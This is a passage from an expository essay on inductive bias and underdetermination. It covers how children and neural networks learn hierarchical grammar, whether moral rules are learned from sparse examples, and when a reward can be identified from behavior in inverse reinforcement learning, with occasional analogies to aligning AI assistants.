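An example with invented numbers shows how this can favor hierarchy. Suppose noun phrases come in 20 patterns, such as "the man", "the tall man" and "the man who is tall". Each pattern takes 10 bits to describe and can appear in three places in a sentence. A grammar without phrases has to describe all 20 patterns separately for each place, which takes 600 bits. A hierarchical grammar describes them once, which takes 200 bits, and might need another 100 bits for the rules that let it reuse them. If both grammars encode the sample equally well, the hierarchical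 one is 300 bits shorter overall, which means odds of $2^{300}$ to 1 in its favor. But if the sample contains only three patterns, the totals are 90 bits without phrases and 130 bits with them, so the grammar without phrases is favored.

Perfors and colleagues found a similar switch in real speech. Grammars without phrase structure scored better on the smallest samples, but hierarchical grammars scored better on larger ones. The hierarchical grammar that scored best could also handle the deciding questions without having seen any. In such a grammar, "the man who is tall" is a noun phrase, so it can go wherever "the man" can, including between "is" and "happy".

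If this is right, a learner with a general preference for short descriptions can come to prefer hierarchical rules from ordinary sentences, so a preference for such rules doesn't have to be innate or specific to language. But Perfors and colleagues gave the learner quite a lot of help. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so the learner didn't have to work out which words were nouns, and they supplied the grammars it compared, including the hierarchical ones. Their result may therefore explain why a learner that can already represent hierarchical grammars would prefer them, but it doesn't explain how a child would come up with them.

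### What networks do with an ambiguous training set

Researchers can use neural networks to test the argument without supplying any grammars. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, generated simple English sentences from a vocabulary of 75 words and trained networks either to repeat a statement or to turn it into a question. All the questions in training fit both rules. During training, the networks only repeated statements like "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". They were then tested on turning these statements into questions. A network that had learned the hierarchical rule would begin the question with "do", and one that had learned the linear rule would begin it with "don't".

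They varied two features of the networks that have no obvious connection to grammar. The first was the recurrent unit, which updates the network's memory after each word. They used a simple recurrent network (SRN), a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or a long short-term memory (LSTM). The second was attention, which gives a network access to individual earlier words while it produces its answer and can select those words by position or by content. They trained each combination 100 times from different random starting points. The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main-clause auxiliary, as the hierarchical rule requires.

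| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed in training | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Engineers often treat GRUs and LSTMs as interchangeable, and here both produced the right output on most cases like those in training, but they differed sharply on the deciding cases. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to how the networks store numbers in memory. A GRU keeps these numbers between −1 and 1, while part of an LSTM's memory has no such limit. Without the limit, a network can count words more easily, which helps it find the first auxiliary. When the researchers removed the limit from the GRU with attention by position, its share of hierarchical answers fell from 78 to 54 percent. Adding a limit to the corresponding LSTM raised its share from 5 to 43 percent. Even networks of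 identical design differed greatly from one random start to another.

So a network can have a strong bias that nobody intended, from a source that seemed irrelevant. Designing in the right bias was also difficult. One network, whose memory was organized to encourage it to build up sentence structure by itself, gave the hierarchical answer only 5 percent of the time. Only networks that received each sentence's correct structure and had an architecture built around it favored hierarchical rules on both this task and a second one, about verb tense. Marking the structure in the input of an ordinary network was not enough. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require built-in structure, at least for learners that have only text.

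Later experiments weakened this conclusion. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists several other changes that have led networks to hierarchical rules. Shikhar Murty and colleagues (2023) got transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to adopt such rules by continuing to train the networks long after they had fitted the training data. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) found that networks behaved more hierarchically when their training objective was to predict the next word. Tian Qin and colleagues (2025) traced hierarchical behavior partly to sentences with clauses nested deep inside one another. None of these changes builds grammar into the network. But most of this work used artificial sentences, so it is weak evidence about whether the speech children hear would have the same effect.

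### Networks that get a child's share of words

Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next word in 9.6 million words of speech spoken to North American children. The networks learned a good deal of grammar, and most runs scored above 90 percent on many standard tests. The researchers then gave the networks statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", each with six possible questions made by moving, copying or leaving out different auxiliaries.

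The networks most often chose questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?" The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", and a reader can tell that "has" is wrong only from the final verb, "try". Two of the six options fit a fully hierarchical rule. The LSTMs chose one of these 26 percent of the time and the transformers 27 percent, less than the 33 percent expected from random picking. Yedetore and colleagues trained other networks directly on 10,870 pairs of statements and questions, but these also failed to learn the hierarchical rule. Their answers depended partly on word order and partly on which words a sentence contained.

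Children hear more than the speech addressed to them, so Yang and colleagues used a broader mix of conversations, film subtitles, stories and simple articles. They estimate that children hear roughly 10 to 50 million words by age five. For each amount of text, they built one version of the training data without any deciding sentences and one with such sentences at their natural rate, about 0.2 percent for questions. They then measured how often a network gave the higher probability to the correct sentence in a pair, so guessing would score 50 percent.

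On questions, transformers trained on 10 million words scored 55.7 percent without the deciding sentences and 55.0 percent with them. At 50 million words the scores were 53.8 and 54.1 percent, and at 100 million the score was 51.9. These results nearly answer Pullum and Scholz's challenge experimentally. At that rate, fifty million words of mostly spoken English contain thousands of deciding questions, and they made almost no difference to these networks' scores.

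The networks did better on other points of grammar that linguists cite in the same argument. For example, "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is a possible English question, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not, though parents never explain why. Transformers scored 68 percent on restrictions of this kind after training on 10 million words, with no example to settle which form is correct. Their score on the rule for which noun "herself" or "himself" can refer to improved from 53 percent after 10 million words to 73 percent after 100 million. Children reach about 90 percent on tests of that rule by the age of six. Yang and colleagues warn against comparing the numbers directly because the children did different tasks, but the networks clearly learned less than children do, even with more words.

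They also tried building in the kinds of bias that cognitive scientists have proposed. One network was first trained on strings of matching brackets, another's attention followed the grammatical structure of each sentence, and a third began with a short memory that gradually lengthened, as a child's does. Following sentence structure helped most on general grammar tests and somewhat on questions, but no bias helped consistently on the points of grammar at issue. The networks' failures therefore give nativists little support, since adding the sort of structure they recommend didn't close the gap with children either.

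Much of this research centers on the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to train language models on amounts of text that a child could plausibly encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) says its two main tracks allow up to 10 million and 100 million words. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 percent of the first year's data was developmentally plausible, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 competition, which could show how many of the findings apply only to English. The results so far don't clearly favor either side. Yang and colleagues found that their networks learned the restrictions on questions like the one about Ruth, but they also cite a 2025 study by Chi-Yun Chang and colleagues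 in which networks trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM data failed stricter tests of two such restrictions.

### Can earlier training supply the bias?

If a learner needs a bias toward hierarchical rules, it might acquire one from other data. Alex Warstadt and colleagues studied this in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) by pretraining versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words and comparing them with the public version, which had trained on about 30 billion. They then taught each model to sort sentences into two groups, using ambiguous training sets in which a grammatical feature, such as the form of the main verb, and a surface feature, such as the presence of a particular word, always indicated the same group.

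Models with little pretraining could already represent the grammatical features, since they learned to sort by them when no other feature worked. But when a surface feature also worked, they tended to use that instead. Only the public model regularly chose the grammatical feature. Models with more pretraining also needed fewer deciding examples in the training set before they switched to the grammatical feature, just as a learner with more favorable prior odds needed fewer betting conversations. Similarly, a model could understand what is good for a user and still not act on it when a simpler rule also fits its training.

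A bias learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with subject-verb agreement, which follows a hierarchical rule. In "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", the verb agrees with "dogs", although "donkey" is closer. They first trained networks on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese, with or without sentences that reveal this rule. Then they trained all the networks on English text with such sentences removed, and tested them on pairs of English sentences where guessing scores 50 percent.

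When the first language was also English, seeing the revealing sentences raised accuracy from 56.0 to 61.5 percent. The gain was 1.7 points with German as the first language, 1.0 with Russian and 0.5 with Japanese. On a smaller test built from naturally occurring sentences, the German training lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The benefit disappeared when both stages used English but every word had a new code in the second, so that the stages shared a grammar but no vocabulary. What the networks learned about hierarchy was evidently tied to particular words. These were small networks, and larger ones may learn more abstractly, but the result is a reason not to assume that a good bias in one domain will appear in another.

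### What remains of the nativist case

Large language models have refuted the strongest form of the argument, that no learner could master such rules from examples without built-in grammar. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as Yang and colleagues' networks but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7 percent on their question test. OpenAI's much more recent GPT-5.4, which like GPT-2 was given no rule about auxiliaries, scored above 90 percent on every category Yang and colleagues tested.

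Nativists reply that children manage with far less data, and the experiments with child-sized data support them on this. Legate and Yang argued from what children achieve by age three, so the success of models trained on billions of words of internet text has no bearing on their argument. Even with plenty of text, models may imitate human grammar incompletely. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024) found that language models that had learned the general restrictions on questions missed some of the known exceptions.

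But when a network fails after training on only as many words as a child hears, its own biases may be the cause. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that a model with so little data mostly reflects its inductive bias, meaning its architecture, starting weights and way of learning. McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs chose the linear rule at least partly because they could count, and nothing suggests that children's brains have the same quirk. As Yedetore and colleagues acknowledge, children also learn from more than strings of words, since they hear sentences in situations that help them work out what the speaker means. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language too, so sight can't be essential, but touch, shared activity and the child's own attempts to be understood could still help.

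The evidence supports the claim that children have some bias that leads them to hierarchical rules from few examples, but it doesn't prove that this bias is innate and specific to grammar. Perfors and colleagues showed that a more general preference could in principle lead a learner to such rules, though nobody has yet built a learner that does this from what a child actually hears.

### A method for testing claims about bias

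The dispute has produced a four-step test of whether a learner's data or its bias explains what it learned, and the test also works for subjects other than grammar.

1. **Name the rival rules.** They should all fit the training data and disagree somewhere else. It pays to include unattractive ones. With six options instead of two, Yedetore and colleagues could see that their networks favored a rule that was partly linear and partly hierarchical.
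2. **Count the deciding data.** A count needs a denominator and some independent standard of how much is enough. If the researcher controls the training, it is better still to remove the deciding examples, put them back and see what changes.
3. **Build a learner without the supposed bias.** If it learns the right rule from the same data, the bias wasn't necessary. If it fails, the bias may be necessary, or the learner may have some other bias that led it astray, so it helps to try several different designs.
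4. **Test it on deciding cases.** These have to vary in their superficial features as well. Otherwise a learner can pass for an irrelevant reason, as the word-pair model did thanks to "who is".

Conversations in which a request would harm the person making it can distinguish between the two rules in the assistant example. If a developer suspects that the model's preference comes from pretraining, they can check by building a learner with the same alignment training but different pretraining. The tests should include harmful requests unrelated to gambling, because a model that had learned "do what the user asks, except about gambling" would pass any test that stayed close to the examples.

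## Are moral rules also learned from too few examples?

Children learn morality mostly from small incidents, as when an adult tells them off for biting, snatching a toy or pulling the cat's tail. Within a few years, they confidently judge situations that no adult has ever discussed with them. Several philosophers have argued that these judgments go beyond what children have been taught, as the rule for forming questions seems to, and that part of morality must therefore be innate.

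### Do children know more than adults teach them?

In the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators began asking young children about different kinds of misbehavior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, children reacted very differently to one child hitting another than to someone wearing pajamas to school. In Turiel's account, people think breaking a moral rule is more serious than breaking a convention, explain that it is wrong because it harms someone, and consider it wrong whatever the authorities say. Wearing pajamas to school only breaks a convention, so it would be fine if the teacher allowed it.

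The philosopher Susan Dwyer based a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument on this distinction in 1999, which her critic Jesse Prinz sets out in *Is Morality Innate?* Children start to draw the distinction when they are two to three years old. Parents don't explain it, and they punish breaches of both kinds of rule. Parenting styles vary a great deal, yet children all over the world seem to end up with the same distinction. Dwyer concluded that they have an innate capacity for it. *Poverty of Stimulus in Ethics* (2004), a blog post about the argument, objects that it relies on incredulity, since children may be able to learn something even if nobody can think how.

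Prinz's main reply is that children get better evidence than Dwyer supposed. Parents punish both moral and conventional breaches, but he cites studies in which they tended to respond to moral breaches by asserting power and talking about rights, and to conventional ones by reasoning and talking about social order. Other children also react differently to the two. They laugh at a child who comes to school in pajamas, while a child who starts fights makes enemies. But the parents in these studies had three-year-olds, and Dwyer's argument concerns children who may be only two. For younger children, Prinz presumes the same holds and offers his own observations of four toddlers at a party. He doesn't count what children actually see and hear, as Legate and Yang did for questions.

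Dwyer could also answer that children have to judge acts very unlike any they have been punished for. Experience may teach a child not to bully, but not that axe murder or embezzlement is wrong. Prinz responds that adults tell children not to harm others, and that this formula covers the new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think where no such formula exists, as with rules about rank or sex. He knows of no moral inference that children make despite insufficient instruction, and challenges nativists to find one.

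The formula "Don't harm others" is less helpful than it seems, partly because, as Prinz himself argues earlier in the essay, every culture permits some harms, such as those in punishment, sport or initiation rites. He thinks the list of exceptions is open-ended, so the formula fits many rules with different exceptions. A child who knows that boxing is allowed and bullying isn't has learned more than the formula, either from further examples or from some bias.

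The cleanest test would be to study a child raised without moral training, but nobody could ethically arrange that. Prinz retells an anecdote about the nearest case, Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. His teacher, the physician Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, once deliberately punished him after two hours of good work. Victor usually accepted punishment, but this time he fought back and bit Itard, who took the bite as proof of a sense of justice. By then, however, Itard had long been punishing Victor for stealing, which could have taught him when punishment was deserved. Victor may also have simply been upset, since even rats can react violently when they are punished instead of getting a reward they expect.

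### Means and side effects

The legal scholar John Mikhail developed the comparison with grammar in his book *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011). Much of his evidence comes from trolley cases, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the bystander case, someone can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people say turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not.

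One explanation is that people distinguish between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, so the plan works only if the trolley hits him. In the bystander case, the five would survive even if the side track were empty. But the two cases also differ in other ways, such as whether the person acting has to touch the victim, so Mikhail compared two cases that are much more alike. In both, the side track loops back toward the five, so the trolley will still kill them unless something on the loop stops it. In one version, a heavy man on the track stops it. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. About half of people accept turning the trolley in the first version, and around two thirds do in the second. The distinction therefore seems to matter even when little else changes, but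 it accounts for only a small part of the difference in how people judge the bystander and footbridge cases.

People who draw this distinction usually can't state it. *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998) reports three experiments in which 125 adults judged various actions. The researchers represented each action as an "act tree", a hierarchy of descriptions such as throwing a switch, turning a trolley and killing a man, and used the trees to predict which actions people would permit. The judgments were widely shared and fit the predictions, but people justified them with widely varying principles, none of which explained the judgments. Participants often seemed puzzled when a small change of wording altered their intuitions.

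Mikhail and colleagues reason that principles people can't access consciously are probably not taught explicitly, and they propose that the principles develop from an innate faculty. The first claim is plausible, but people could also learn the principles from examples without noticing. Few English speakers could state the rule that makes the plural ending sound like *s* in "cats" and *z* in "dogs", but they learned it from other speakers. To show that the moral principles are innate, Mikhail and colleagues would have to show that children could not have learned them from the examples they encounter.

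### The size principle

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who works with psychologists, argues with Kumar and other colleagues in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) that children can learn subtle moral distinctions from sparse and ambiguous evidence. They can do so by using the size principle, under which a learner should favor the narrowest rule that fits the examples, and favor it more strongly as the number of examples grows. In a talk on this work, Nichols (2015) tied the principle to research by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum on how children learn words. If someone points to three Dalmatians in a row and calls each one a "fep", the word probably means Dalmatian, because if it meant dog, the examples would likely have included a poodle or a terrier.

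The principle follows from Bayes' rule and an assumption about where examples come from. Write $|h|$ for the number of kinds of case that a rule $h$ covers, and suppose that each example is a random draw from the cases the true rule covers, all equally likely. A case that fits the rule then has probability $1/|h|$, and $n$ independent examples that all fit have probability $1/|h|^n$. If both a narrow and a broad rule fit all the examples, the likelihood ratio is

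$$\frac{P(D\mid\text{narrow})}{P(D\mid\text{broad})}=\left(\frac{|\text{broad}|}{|\text{narrow}|}\right)^{n}.$$

Suppose a child at a new school sees a teacher scold three classmates, each for taking someone's food. The rule might be "don't take other children's food", which covers 4 kinds of case, or "don't take other children's things", which covers 16. The three examples favor the narrow rule by $(16/4)^3$, or 64 to 1. If the child had started out favoring the broad rule by 10 to 1, the odds would now be 6.4 to 1 for the narrow one. In the assistant example, the conversations that each doubled the odds for "asks" did so by the same principle, with sizes 1 and 2.

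But learners still need biases other than a preference for narrow rules. The principle also favors combining patterns. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* discusses learners who hear three-syllable strings that end in "di" and also begin with a repeated syllable. With 8 possible syllables, 64 strings have the ending and 64 have the repetition, but only 8 have both, so each string they hear favors the combined pattern by 8 to 1 over either pattern alone. The same principle favors a rule that forbids exactly the three things the teacher scolded. The three examples favor that rule over the food rule by $(4/3)^3$, about 2.4 to 1, so the child will prefer the food rule only if the child's prior favors it by more than that.

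The result also depends on where the examples come from, as with the missing high-stakes demonstrations. Suppose teachers would object to taking any of the 16 kinds of thing, but 90% of what children take from each other is food. Each example then favors the food rule by only 10 to 9, and three together favor it by about 1.4 to 1 instead of 64 to 1. If someone else picks the cases without regard to the rule and the teacher only says whether each is allowed, three more forbidden cases that both rules cover don't change the odds. How much children can rely on the size principle therefore depends on how adults come to criticize some acts and not others.

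### Acts, outcomes and what people expect of a rule

Nichols and colleagues applied the principle to the difference between doing something and letting it happen. For example, a farm might have a rule about keeping sheep in a field. An act-based rule forbids letting the sheep out, such as by opening a gate. An outcome-based rule also forbids allowing them to get out, such as by walking past a gate that someone else left open. Everyone who breaks the act-based rule also breaks the outcome-based one, so if a learner only sees violations in which people open gates, the examples fit both rules.

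*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of violations and then judged new cases. If the examples all involved someone whose action caused a bad outcome, participants extended the rule to other harmful actions, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome.

That fits the size principle, but the participants needed surprisingly little evidence. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single intentional violation was enough for people to infer an act-based rule. One example provides limited evidence, so people probably expected act-based rules already. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learned this expectation, though an innate bias would also explain it. On their account, most of the rules people encounter are act-based, so people form what Goodman called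 an "overhypothesis", an expectation about what rules are generally like. If 18 of the 20 rules a person knows are act-based, that person might start with odds of 9 to 1 that the next one will be. A single example that favors the act-based version by 4 to 1 then raises the odds to 36 to 1.

Ayars and Nichols tested whether the rules people learn first affect how they interpret a new one. In one study, participants learned either three rules that prohibited only causing an outcome or three that also prohibited allowing it. Participants who learned the broader rules were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing its outcome. In another study, learning three of these broader rules changed people's expectations more than learning one. In the last study, participants who had seen laws that punish people even for accidents were more likely to read a new rule as covering accidents.

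Learning a few rules in an experiment was therefore enough to shift a bias that might have looked innate. The studies don't show where the bias came from, since participants already had it before the experiments, or how children come to distinguish causing from allowing. The work of Perfors and colleagues has a similar gap, because they supplied the grammars their learner compared.

In his 2021 book *Rational Rules*, Nichols extends the approach to other features of morality, with a statistical account of how people come to believe that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. This default settles many cases that no example covers, and it could depend on how adults teach. A child who hears mostly prohibitions has reason to think that anything unmentioned is allowed, while a child who hears mostly permissions might conclude that it is forbidden. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir make a similar argument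 about rules that bind only one's own group. A deep-rooted tribal bias would explain why people are prone to learn such rules, but it isn't necessary, because ordinary statistical inference can lead a learner to adopt a rule limited to the group if the evidence is consistent with it.

People can draw more possible lessons from the results of a choice than from a violation. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, adults made choices in 13 dilemmas and saw the outcomes. About half began by weighing costs and benefits, and the rest began by following a moral rule. Participants learned more when cost-benefit reasoning led to good outcomes than when following rules did. The paper attributes this difference to cost-benefit reasoning being one strategy that applies to every dilemma, while the relevant rules varied. A good outcome from keeping a promise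 might teach someone to rely more on rules in general or only to keep promises.

### How values differ from grammar

Children who talk like the people around them have learned the local language, but when they share those people's values, we can often still ask whether the values are right. Prinz describes the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing. Western players offer 45 percent on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, the average is 26 percent and the most common offer is 15 percent. People who disagree about what is fair usually think that someone could be mistaken, which they wouldn't think about a difference in dialect.

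Learning moral rules from other people makes underdetermination worse, because the same upbringing can fit both "do what people here approve of" and "do what is right." The two rules differ only where the teachers are wrong. Disagreement among teachers can reveal that approval and rightness differ, but the learner still has to work out which side to believe. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people take consensus on a moral claim as evidence that it is universally true. This is often sensible, but it fails when everyone has made the same mistake.

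Criticism, by contrast, makes the problem easier. Parents rarely correct grammar but often correct behavior, so children get plenty of the negative evidence about moral rules that the learners Gold studied lacked about grammar. Parents also explain their corrections. A child who hears only "no" after pulling the cat's tail might conclude that cats, tails or pulling are forbidden. The explanation "that hurts her" rules out most of these interpretations and also applies to kicking the dog. Developers can likewise train a model on reasons along with verdicts.

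Reasons help less when the people giving them don't know what drives their own judgments. The adults whom Mikhail and colleagues interviewed about trolley problems would have taught a child their judgments correctly but explained them wrongly. A learner who trusted the explanations might misjudge new cases even though every verdict in the training was right. But Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, points out that a novice can also pick up an expert's morality from emotional reactions and word choices that the expert never intended as lessons.

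Someone can also know a moral rule without caring about it. People who have learned the grammar of their language generally follow it and have little reason not to. A swindler, however, needs to know what other people consider honest in order to deceive them. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned new moral rules from feedback and applied them in tasks without feedback, but when a rule conflicted with getting the most benefit, they tended to choose the benefit. Their earlier correct answers showed that they knew the rule but not how much weight they would give it.

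Moral learning is underdetermined in a way that grammar learning mostly isn't, because the same behavior can come from different motives. A child who cares about not stealing and a child who has only learned that adults punish it will behave the same way while an adult is watching. Even a complete set of correct moral judgments wouldn't distinguish them. Nichols argues that the gap between knowing a rule and being motivated to follow it is narrower than it seems, because one basic way of representing a rule automatically brings the motivation with it. If he is right, this is because people are built to follow rules, and a learner built differently could represent the same rule without that motivation.

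## Can a reward be recovered from behavior or feedback?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's motives from its behavior. It looks for a reward that would make the observed behavior optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that maximizes a given reward. Solving the inverse problem would help with alignment, because a system that had learned what people are trying to achieve could pursue the same ends in situations that nobody has demonstrated.

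Researchers usually study the problem in a Markov decision process. In each state $s$, an agent chooses an action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$ with some probability, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. A reward that arrives after $t$ steps counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected total discounted reward.

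### Rewards that fit the same behavior

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal, and found that there are always many. A constant reward is always one of them, because if every action in every state gives a reward of 5, all policies get the same total and are therefore optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This preference is an inductive bias, since the behavior gives no reason to choose that reward over the others.

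Other rival rewards are less trivial. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential-based shaping. Over a whole sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2,\dots$ the added terms come to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big)+\gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big)+\gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big)+\cdots=-\Phi(s_0),$$

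because each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't influence its starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Engineers use shaping, which adds extra rewards, to speed up learning, but it can go wrong if the additions don't cancel over a round trip. Klassen's 2016 slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding back and forth forever earns more than arriving. In a 1998 experiment with a similar reward, a simulated cyclist rode in circles. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each move away from the goal,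 the additions cancel, and a round trip costs 2 points, as before. The 1999 paper proves that, apart from rescaling, only additions that cancel in this way are sure to preserve optimal behavior in every environment.

### When does the ambiguity matter?

Some reward functions differ but make the same actions best in every environment, so mistaking one for another does no harm. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second, which doesn't change how the agent's options rank.

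The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards predict the same behavior in the environment where the learner watched the agent but different behavior in another. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a second square, y, may also be worth a little, with the agent passing through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Adding walls can show which explanation is right. If x is now at least 11 steps away, y is at most 4 steps away and the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding too, and a robot that had learned to value only x would have ignored it.

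Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general way to tell whether ambiguity about a reward is harmful. They list the changes to a reward that a given kind of data can't reveal, then check whether any of them would affect the intended use. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would rule out every other reward, and partially identifiable if the data would only narrow it down to a set. The table gives some of their results. A "noisily rational" agent sometimes takes worse actions but takes better ones more often, with probabilities given by a known formula.

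| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| How often a noisily rational agent takes each action | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and any change to transitions the agent can't reach |
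| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behavior | Changes to impossible transitions only |

Most of this ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy if the environment stays the same, but a small change in the environment can make it harmful. Suppose a courier can take a road that always earns 8 or a bridge where 90 percent of parcels stay dry. The true reward for the bridge is 10 for a dry parcel and 0 for a wet one, an average of 9. A rival reward of 0 for a dry parcel and 90 for a wet one also averages 9, so the courier's choices fit both. If the bridge starts to flood and half of the parcels get wet, its average falls to 5 under the true reward but rises to 45 under the rival. A robot that had learned the rival reward would keep taking the bridge, even though the road is now better under the true reward.

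Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any action whose outcome probabilities change. The learned reward can then give that action any average value. Their proof requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action and the state. They also note that if the new environment contains very different states, the learned reward there will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias.

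### Watching the same agent in several environments

Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who chooses the environments could measure how much an agent values each state. First, the experimenter puts the agent in one state and lets it stay there or move to another, to see which it prefers. By repeating this with other pairs, the experimenter finds the best and worst states. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. If it is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30 percent, its current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

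The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough. But the agent has to act optimally, its reward has to stay the same, and the experimenter has to be able to make any action lead anywhere, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-maze method had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most.

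Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need much less control over the environment, but they assume that the agent is noisily rational. Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ for the known amount of randomness in its choices. In a single environment, the rewards that fit its behavior are exactly those of the form

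$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $v(s)$ is the total the agent can expect from state $s$ onward. Any $v$ is consistent with the behavior. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 rewards to find. Since the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, the policy gives only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 unknown.

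The unknown part arises because an action can be attractive either for its immediate reward or for where it leads. A student who studies every evening might enjoy studying or only want good grades. If she stopped caring about the future and still studied, that would suggest enjoyment. Cao and colleagues prove that observing an agent act on the same reward under two known discount factors, or in two known environments, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided the pair is "value-distinguishing". Roughly, the agent's actions must affect what happens next in sufficiently varied ways. If they had no effect on the next state, the agent could never show which states it preferred. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments don't identify the reward if shaping it with one potential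 in the first and another in the second can produce the same alternative reward.

Even a pair of environments that meets the condition may not help much in practice, because if the two are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. But a developer may not need the exact reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a milder condition under which several experts' behavior is enough to find an optimal policy for a new environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous.

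These results support the idea that varied demonstrations can help identify a reward when more demonstrations of the same kind can't, as the betting conversation did in the assistant example. But alignment data come from many people with different aims, and developers can't place each person in a set of specially designed worlds.

### When people make mistakes

People also make systematic mistakes, but the methods above assume that the agent acts optimally or errs at random in a known way. A learner that assumes this must conclude that someone who never wears a seat belt thinks the risk is worth it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore consider a learner that has to infer both a person's reward $R$ and their planner $p$, which turns the reward into behavior and includes the person's biases. The learner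 observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the learner perfect knowledge of $\pi$, so it already knows what the person would do in every situation. No further environment could add anything. Yet all of these pairs fit:

1. a rational planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward $R$ of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
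2. an anti-rational planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward $-R$
3. a planner that has the person's behavior built in and ignores rewards, with a reward of 0 for everything

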